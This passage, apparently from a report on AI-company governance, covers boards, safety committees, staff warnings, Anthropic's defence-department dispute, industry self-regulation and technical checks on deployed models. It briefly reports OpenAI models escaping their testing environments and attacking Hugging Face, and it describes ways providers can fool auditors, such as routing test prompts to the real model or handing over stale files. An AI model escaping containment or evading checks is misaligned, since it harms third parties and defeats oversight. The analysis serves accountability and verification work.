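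Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee is more independent. In late October it consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both chosen by the trust.

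Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation's directors could have weighed that objection. The form therefore lets directors delay a profitable model, but it also gives them wide discretion over what counts as a benefit. Directors who believe that their company's success is good for humanity can sincerely conclude that releasing the model serves the public purpose.

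### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it but can appoint and remove every director. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI confirmed this power in an agreement with California's attorney general.

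This committee can hold back a single dangerous model without putting the whole company at risk, so its power is better suited to that job than any Anthropic's trust has. The trustees' strongest measure is to replace directors, who might then overrule or replace the chief executive. That takes time and could badly disrupt the company, so trustees would hesitate to do it just to delay a model by six weeks.

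The difficulty is that many of the foundation directors above the committee also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. OpenAI has kept the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, off the commercial board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can hear what executives tell the directors without sharing responsibility for the business.

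OpenAI may soon face the same pressures as Anthropic. In June 2026 it confidentially submitted papers for a share offering but hadn't decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). New shareholders would test how far directors who serve on both boards separate the two roles.

### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

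Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed corporation with no trust or foundation above it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 assigned decisions about dangerous capabilities to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. To oppose a launch, members of such a council would have to oppose the managers they work for. Those managers answer to Alphabet's board, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of the votes that elect it. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure before Google turned them down in 2021.

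Google's 2004 prospectus included the motto "Don't be evil", but the motto had no legal force. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earns most of its money from advertising, so it can better afford to delay a model than a company that sells little besides AI models. However, no one outside the ordinary chain of command can require its directors to delay one.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors objected, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

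An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had led OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman, so the episode can't show how the company would have handled a dispute over a dangerous model. But a board's legal power may have little effect if the staff won't work for the person it appoints. The three outside directors who voted to dismiss Altman owned no shares in OpenAI, which made them independent of the investors, but the company still needed the investors' money and the employees' labour. The directors also explained their decision badly, and might have kept more of the staff on their side if they had laid out their evidence on the first day.

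The directors' complaint about candour points to a more ordinary weakness, which is that boards mostly hear about launches from the chief executive. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A board can't review a launch it doesn't know about. Directors who suspect that the chief executive is leaving things out can ask more questions, but the answers will also come from him or his staff.

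Employees would probably react less strongly to a delayed model than to the loss of their chief executive, so the 2023 failure casts less doubt on the committee's power to halt a release than on the power to dismiss a chief executive. The failure may also make directors more reluctant to use either power.

### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

In September 2026 The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to the article as republished by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said no additional security measures followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out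 of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on the problems people reported, according to The Straits Times (2026), which carried the same article. The reporters had seen the messages, so there is little doubt that the exchange took place, but only the employees' word supports the claim that nothing changed afterwards. Executives at a large company also receive many warnings, and a newspaper is most likely to hear about the ones that came true. Still, the executives reportedly responded about the release date and didn't tell the employees that the monitoring was adequate.

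These warnings may not have been isolated. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, adds that, according to employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. Chief executives normally delegate security, but when a company's president must both keep releases on time and decide whether testing is secure, he has a conflict of interest over any warning that would delay a release.

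### What a reporting channel adds

Staff can see breaches that outsiders can't. For example, an engineer at Google would have known the facts that could settle the dispute over Deep Think. Employees can also tell whether a monitor is switched on and how many colleagues can copy a model's weights.

A reporting channel lets employees raise concerns with someone other than their manager. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, staff could anonymously report suspected violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to give them a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to board members. Without that route, the officer would have been judging complaints about himself.

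A warning is more likely to reach the board if an evaluator has a second way to send it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-founded warning must pass through four people to get from an evaluator to the board, and each passes it on 80% of the time. The board then receives it only 41% of the time. If the evaluator can also write directly to a director, who reads and understands the message 80% of the time, the chance that the board learns of the problem rises to 88%. The true figure would be lower, because an evaluator worried about a promotion may use neither route.

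An anonymous report gives little protection if only six people know that a test failed, because the company can soon work out who sent it. People who leave the company may not be free to speak either. OpenAI's exit agreements once threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms in May 2024 after Vox reported them. Whistleblower laws may protect some of these people, but an internal policy protects them only if the employer follows it.

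A channel for raising concerns is also of limited use when leaders already know about the problem, as the two OpenAI employees found. Their emails did create a dated record of what executives knew. Executives have a reason to give better answers if they expect a director, a court or a newspaper to read them one day.

### The case for relying on insiders

Internal governance has advantages that no outside check can fully match. Insiders can examine unreleased models, raw test results and private messages without negotiating for access, and they already understand systems that an outsider would need months to learn. They can discuss a security hole without revealing it to attackers, and they can act the same day, as OpenAI did when it rewrote GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night. Unlike an auditor who arrives shortly before release, insiders can also object before a company has spent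 hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, when the plan is still easy to change.

Companies whose leaders care about safety have the most to gain from internal governance. These leaders may want to hear bad news and still not hear it, because their subordinates guess what they would prefer. A safety officer who has a real mandate and reports directly to the board corrects this without any threat of punishment.

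Internal overseers depend on the people they oversee for their jobs and much of their information. They may also hold shares that would lose value if they stopped a launch. Even an honest safety officer who has lost three arguments about delays may stay silent the next time, saving the objection for a more serious problem, and that may be a reasonable choice each time.

### Making the checkers less dependent

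To make a safety committee less dependent on executives for information, the most useful change would probably be to require its written approval for high-risk releases. A committee that can only halt a release must first discover a problem, and the launch goes ahead if it does nothing. If its approval is required, the launch has to wait for it, so executives have a reason to bring it the evidence early. This would cause some delay for harmless models, which a company could limit by requiring approval only for models near a danger threshold.

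The committee could also appoint the safety officer, set the officer's pay and have sole power to dismiss them. Many listed companies treat their head of internal audit similarly. A budget for the committee's own technical advisers would help, as would the power to question evaluators without executives in the room. Six companies accepted an independent board committee under the White House accord of September 2026, and terms like these will largely determine how independent those committees are.

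Anthropic's trustees own no stake in the company, but they serve one-year terms and depend on one another's votes to stay. Longer terms without re-election would make it easier for a trustee to take positions the other trustees dislike. The trustees could commit to filling an empty board seat within, say, 60 days, so that their majority doesn't lapse again through delay. The agreement that governs the trust was secret at least until the offering. Publishing it in full would let outsiders see who can dissolve the trust and with how many votes.

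With almost no effort, a company could require any executive who rejects a written safety warning to send it, with the reasons for rejecting it, to the safety committee within a week. This rule would have put the two OpenAI employees' emails in front of directors who had no release schedule to meet, months before the models escaped. The directors might have agreed with the executives, but they would have had to record their agreement in writing.

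## Reputation and pressure from customers, staff and rivals

An AI company known for breaking its word may lose customers and researchers. Its executives can overrule a safety officer, but they can't force customers or researchers to stay. If the loss would be large enough, the company has a reason to keep a promise that no court or regulator could enforce.

### How a reputation can hold a promise in place

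The case for relying on reputation is that a company that deals with the same customers repeatedly can lose future business by breaking its promises. Suppose, using invented numbers, that being trusted earns a company $150m a year, mostly from banks and hospitals that wouldn't buy from a careless vendor. The company values income 20% less for each year it has to wait, partly because it may not survive to collect it. Its future income from being trusted is then worth $600m today. If a breach would certainly come out and destroy that reputation, the company would lose more than it gained by breaking a promise to save $500m.

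The result depends on three conditions. First, breaches must become known. If the chance of discovery is only 50%, the expected loss falls to $300m and breaking the promise is profitable. Second, the audience must care about breaches. If customers who bring in two thirds of that income would stay anyway, the company risks only $200m. Third, the company must expect to need its reputation later. If it values each year at 70% of the one before, its reputation is worth $350m, which is also less than the saving.

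AI companies may not meet the last condition when it matters most. If a company's leaders believe the first developer of superhuman AI will dominate the market, they have less reason to worry about what customers will think of the company afterwards. Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A bank will leave a vendor that leaks its data, but it has much less reason to leave one whose model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

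Reputation has some advantages over law, though. Customers and staff can conclude that a company has let them down even if its promise was imprecise, and they can punish it for rewriting a promise as well as for breaking one. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's staff helped to bring Altman back within four days, although they were defending a chief executive and not a safeguard. Rivals have a motive to read one another's safety reports closely and publicise failures. A company that publicly reverses itself also makes its later promises less credible.

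### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

In 2026 Anthropic kept a promise despite serious consequences for the company. US defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200m over two years. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see directly how the department used Claude.

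In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law didn't address the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

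Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even unrelated business. The department then made formal designations under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing before acting. The statute in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. The government's own conduct also suggested that Anthropic was not such an adversary. On 4 March, a day after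 the formal designation, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei had written, "I think we are very close here".

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reviewed the other designation, made under a broader 2018 law. In April the court declined to suspend the designation, weighing the conduct of an active military conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic couldn't switch off a model already in use, but it shaped Claude's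 behaviour each time it trained a new version, and the department couldn't keep using old versions forever.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). For now, the department can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but the California ruling removes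 the wider ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor of critical military AI reserves control over lawful uses. The government can reasonably refuse to depend on such a vendor, and Judge Lin agreed that the department was free to buy from someone else. But that concern doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude in work that has nothing to do with the military.

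Before the injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would eliminate at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was suing over its losses, and the government pointed out that the company's valuation had risen. The injunction had by then prevented most of the damage, so the estimate was never tested. After the September ruling, lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

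### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to OpenAI, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said a few days later that it had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said that it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, and that OpenAI staff with security clearance would stay involved.

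OpenAI's weapons term is weaker than Anthropic's because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and the department writes some of those rules. If the department dropped its policy on human control and no law required it, OpenAI's limit would disappear without any change to the contract. The surveillance term depends heavily on the word "intentional", since an analyst may collect a lot of information about Americans while looking for something else.

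Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI kept a safety layer that let it notice and block some misuse. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed this layer as "safety theater". He may be right, but he wrote the memo just after Anthropic lost the customer to OpenAI. Outsiders can't inspect the safety layer, so they can't tell whether OpenAI's systems or Anthropic's stricter contract would have prevented more misuse.

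### Why Anthropic kept one promise and withdrew another

Anthropic's leaders dropped their well-known general pause commitment on 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum. That same week, they risked billions of dollars to keep another promise.

The reasoning of Anthropic's leaders can explain both decisions. A company that refuses to take part in mass surveillance avoids complicity whatever its rivals do, but Anthropic's leaders thought the value of a pause depended on what rivals did. The potential losses also differed, since Anthropic could lose the military as a customer and still build leading models, while a long pause might have ended its place among the leading developers.

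Concern for its reputation would have pushed Anthropic in the same direction. Because of Hegseth's deadline, everyone would know by Friday evening whether Anthropic had given in, and giving in to a public threat would have been humiliating. The pause commitment had no such deadline, so Anthropic could withdraw it with a long explanation, and critics could not point to a dangerous model as the result. Within the dispute, too, the restrictions Anthropic gave up in the negotiations were far less well known than the two it kept.

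It is hard to say how much reputation contributed to Anthropic's refusal. The company told the department that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and if it meant this, it would have refused even in private. However, Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, so staff at rival companies were willing to oppose the government publicly over another firm's promise.

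The dispute also shows that outside power doesn't always make promises more reliable, since the government tried to punish Anthropic for keeping its word. It raised the amount Anthropic stood to lose from a contract worth at most $200m to, by Anthropic's estimate, billions. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to win an injunction. And Anthropic's refusal didn't prevent the uses it objected to, because the department could turn to other vendors.

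### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The US chemical industry offers a broader test of how well reputation works across an industry than one company's behaviour in one week. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association therefore created Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt.

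The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies chose their own targets, and each year they assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to check the reports. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

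In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme's members nevertheless cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's actual emissions with an estimate based on its size and line of business.

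Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. They had the most to hide but also the most to learn from the programme, so their membership isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that compared each company only with itself over time. It is safer to conclude that King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

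Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than others, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only toxic emissions, so it could have missed improvements in worker safety or emergency planning. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and Lenox told a student newspaper that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Public pressure may therefore have worked quite well on chemical companies, but King and Lenox detected no additional effect from the companies' joint promise.

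The promise may even have weakened the pressure. King and Lenox suggest that a shared code can act as a smoke screen. Without one, careful and careless companies would respond to criticism differently, and outsiders could tell them apart. Once they all sign the same code, the careless ones are harder to pick out. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster while members kept to their previous pace, perhaps because critics concentrated on non-members. The sixteen AI companies that agreed at Seoul to publish safety frameworks all received the same credit at the time, including those that never published one.

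A shared reputation also gives each company a reason to leave safety work to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. An AI company that causes a disaster would likewise damage public trust in its competitors. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and the public knows several by name, so a careless one would find it harder to go unnoticed than one chemical company among 160.

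Having few companies in an industry may not be enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an association of US nuclear plant operators that reportedly did much to reduce the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, they competed less with one another, and it had the backing of a government regulator. It twice gave its own assessments to that regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

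By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its original codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, and its association later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business), King writes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He cites a government report that credits his research with Lenox with directly helping Responsible Care to improve. This is good evidence that embarrassing findings can lead an industry to tighten its rules, but it doesn't show that certification reduced pollution. An auditor can certify that a company has a sound procedure for managing waste without requiring it to produce less.

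King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made factories report their emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI companies publish no comparable yearly figure for the danger their models create. If members of an AI safety programme were improving more slowly than other companies, nobody might notice for a long time.

### A model of an AI race with promises and penalties

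Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, used game theory to study what penalties might add to voluntary promises. In their model, two developers race to complete about 100 steps of work. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs 1 unit, or ignores them and works 1.5 times as fast. The two share 4 units of income per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also gets a prize of 10,000 units, which the developers split if they tie. A developer that always ignores precautions risks a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

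The table shows what a developer earns per round, on average, when that probability is 50%.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 76.2 | 38.5 |

Whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by being unsafe, so both end up with 38.5 when they would each have earned 51 if both had been safe. With these settings, this conflict between individual and joint interests arises when the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, the developers choose safety on their own. Below it, they earn more if they both ignore precautions.

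Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be safe. A promise takes effect only if both developers make it, and the other developer or an outside institution can slow down one that breaks it. Developers that don't sign face no penalty. The most successful signatories in the middle range take precautions if their rival has also signed, and punish it if it cheats. If it hasn't signed, they ignore precautions too.

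In the table, two signatories earn 51 each. A signatory that meets a non-signatory earns 38.5, the same as a non-signatory earns when it meets another. Apart from a fee for making the promise, a developer therefore loses nothing by signing and gains whenever its rival signs too. In simulations of 100 developers that tended to copy whichever strategies earned most, signatories of this kind came to dominate much of the middle range. When the risk was low, most developers didn't sign and ignored precautions. Penalising every unsafe developer, by contrast, also suppressed risk-taking in cases where the developers would jointly have gained from it.

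For punishment by a rival to work, it has to slow the cheat much more than the punisher. In one version, it cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's only from 1 to 0.7, so the honest developer pulls ahead. In another, punishing the cheat reduces the honest developer's speed to zero, and the cheat wins the race. Han and colleagues found that cheats could persist when punishment was inefficient. Penalties from an institution had similar results to efficient punishment by a rival, without requiring the rival to sacrifice anything.

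The model leaves out the public. A disaster destroys the reckless developer's gains and harms nobody else. So when Han and colleagues describe unsafe development as collectively preferable at low risk, this means preferable for the developers as a group. With the settings above, a 30% chance of disaster counts as low. If a disaster could also kill people outside the race, safety would be worth requiring at much lower risks, and a developer's freedom not to sign would look less attractive.

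The result also depends on cheats being easy to identify. In practice, a developer usually can't see whether a rival has switched off a monitor or skipped a test. It is also unclear how one company would slow another down. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation, but that again depends on people noticing the cheating and caring about it. Competition law might prevent companies from agreeing on stronger penalties. King and Lenox note that it often limits what an industry association can do to its members.

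Signatories in the model can choose whether to promise, but they can't change the terms during the race once they have. Like the signatories' strategy, Anthropic's current policy makes some of the company's delays depend on rivals taking comparable care. But Anthropic can amend that policy, and no rival or institution has agreed to slow the company down if it goes ahead anyway.

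## Technical checks on which model and rules are running

Customers who see only a hosted model's answers can look for changes by comparing those answers over time, without asking the company's permission. Stronger evidence requires the company to publish a fingerprint of its files and then show that those files produced the answers.

### Comparing the answers

Models generate text partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ even if nothing has changed. A tester therefore has to compare many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected one batch of answers from a hosted model and another from a trusted copy, then counted how often two answers had the same token (a word or part of one) in the same position.

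Suppose, with invented numbers, that two 50-token answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, as do two from the hosted model, but one answer from each matches in only 9. The test adds the two within-model averages and subtracts twice the between-model average, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Identical models would score about 0. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester pools the answers, splits them randomly into two batches many times, and counts how often the score is 6 or higher.

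Gao and colleagues detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations were watermarks and quantisation, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per test, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, chance would explain fewer than one of these. A difference doesn't prove deception, however, because the same weights can give different answers on different software.

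*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that the same test did no better than chance when a provider hid its use of a quantised model by sending it only 20% of requests. Classifiers trained to tell the original models' text from quantised models' text were right about half the time. Benchmark scores were little help either, since one large Llama model scored 78.2% on a standard knowledge test before quantisation and 77.8% after. A provider can also recognise an auditor's prompts and send those to the real model. Unintentional faults, such as Anthropic's 2025 misrouting bug, can also affect too few requests for these methods to detect.

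Some services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to check whether a model has changed. The method sends the model the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average probabilities with earlier ones. The paper tests it against two older methods on 290 altered versions of five small models. The accuracy score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so guessing scores 0.5.

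| Method | Accuracy score | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers, as Gao and colleagues did | 0.670 | $146 |
| Asking 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Tracking probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The method is cheap enough to run continuously. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 services at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. They could not tell whether a provider had changed the model or only the software and chips that run it. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs, and a provider can stop returning them to avoid scrutiny.

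A newer method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the reply. At the model's lowest randomness setting, most prompts always get the same first token, but a tied prompt can get either. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie. If a prompt used to produce two tokens equally often and now produces the same one 20 times in a row, the odds against that happening by luck are about 500,000 to 1. The researchers find tied prompts by sending random texts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. They tried the method on 131 services, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.

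Users of Claude or ChatGPT have no trusted copy of the weights, so they can only compare the model's current outputs with its earlier ones. That can detect a change but not a model that was wrong from the start. People who do have the weights can run stricter tests. For instance, *DiFR* (2025) describes repeating a calculation with the same random seed, which leaves a provider far less room to produce a different answer that still looks plausible.

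These tests are also poorly suited to checking the safeguards that matter most. A new system prompt will often change how a model answers the prompt "x", but turning on a filter that blocks only requests about biological weapons won't. To test that filter, an outsider has to send requests it should block, and may lose their account for doing so.

### Publishing a fingerprint

A company can commit itself to a set of files without revealing them. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one character in the file gives a completely different string. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same string.

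Suppose a company publishes the hashes of three files on 1 March. Its filter settings block any request that a classifier rates as at least 80% likely to be dangerous. On 10 April, after complaints about refusals, the company raises the threshold to 95%. On 1 June an auditor asks for the files and hashes them again. The table gives the first four characters of each invented hash.

| File | Published on 1 March | Recomputed on 1 June |
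|---|---|---|
| Weights | 91c4 | 91c4 |
| System prompt | 0e7b | 0e7b |
| Filter settings | 4b90 | d27a |

The auditor now knows that the filter settings have changed, but not whether the change was justified. If the only secret in the file is a percentage, anyone can find it by hashing all 101 whole-number settings and seeing which one gives 4b90. To prevent this, the company has to add a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveal that number only to the auditor.

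The company could easily defeat this check by keeping a copy of the March settings and handing it over in June. All three hashes would match, even though every request since 10 April had gone through the weaker filter. A hash identifies a file, but it doesn't show which file a server used to answer a particular customer.

The same gap exists inside a single computer. Software may check a model file on the main processor and then copy it to the graphics chip (GPU) that runs it, and an attacker could alter the file during the copy. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes checking the file on the GPU itself to remove that opportunity.

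### Signed logs and receipts

A signed public log makes a company's history harder to rewrite. Each time the company changes a file, it publishes the file's new hash and the date with a digital signature that only it can produce. Every entry also contains a hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones, and anyone who kept a copy will notice. This keeps the company from backdating a change or showing different histories to different people.

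A company that publishes a log of its changes can still leave one out, as xAI did in its public record of Grok's prompts. Having the release software write the log would prevent accidental omissions, but not deliberate ones.

The company could go further and attach a signed receipt to every answer, listing the hashes of the model and rules used to produce it. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a receipt "is a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect". That is true, but a signed false statement is still useful evidence if an employee or a court later produces the server's records. Without the receipt, the company could claim it never said which model was running.

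Receipts and dated hashes would have helped in the dispute over Google's Deep Think. A receipt from 12 February 2026 would have identified the model in use. If Google had also published a hash of its safety test report the day before, it could later have shown that the report predated the launch, without making its contents public. The hash would not have shown that the tests were good.

Ordinary logs are much more common than either. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, logs are the level of proof companies can offer an auditor in production today, but Amazon's Bedrock service does not log model requests by default.

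### A chip that vouches for its software

Hardware attestation lets customers check what is running using a chip's signature, rather than relying on the company's word. The chip has a protected area that the computer's owner cannot normally read or alter, even with full control of the operating system. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software that loads into this area, and that software can hash the weights, system prompt and filter settings. The chip signs the results with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A customer checks the signature, compares the hashes with the published ones, and encrypts a request so that only the protected area can read it. If the company has loaded a different filter, the hashes won't match and the customer can withhold the request.

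This closes the gap in the June example if outsiders know what the hashed software does. Otherwise, a program could report the hash of one model and send the request to another. Cai and colleagues therefore call for open-source software in the protected area and a reliable way to distribute the expected hashes. The list must also be current, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. An old list may include a version with a known security hole.

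Attestation slows a model only slightly. When Cai and colleagues used it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, output speed fell by 15% with a single user but only 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to normal commercial use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a loss of under 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

Large models need several GPUs, but the protected area used to cover only one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described this as the central limitation in April 2026. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) was describing systems that extend the protection across several GPUs and encrypt the links between them. These systems can serve a large model, though training one can take thousands of chips.

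Customers who rely on attestation have to trust the chip maker instead of the AI company. If someone steals the chip maker's signing keys or finds a flaw in the chip's design, signatures from affected chips prove nothing. Customers also have to trust whoever has physical access to the machines. noze notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 protection covers. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it is more serious when the company being checked is an AI company that runs its own data centre and can open the machines.

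Song adds that Nvidia's system doesn't cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. Google could build a similar system for TPUs, but it would then be vouching for its own models with its own hardware.

Companies also have their own reasons to use attestation. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines that started with the right software. They called it "just a sketch". It would protect model weights from theft, and it could use much of the same technology as a public check. But outsiders would learn nothing from it unless the company published the measurements and let them verify the signatures.

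### Proving the calculation itself

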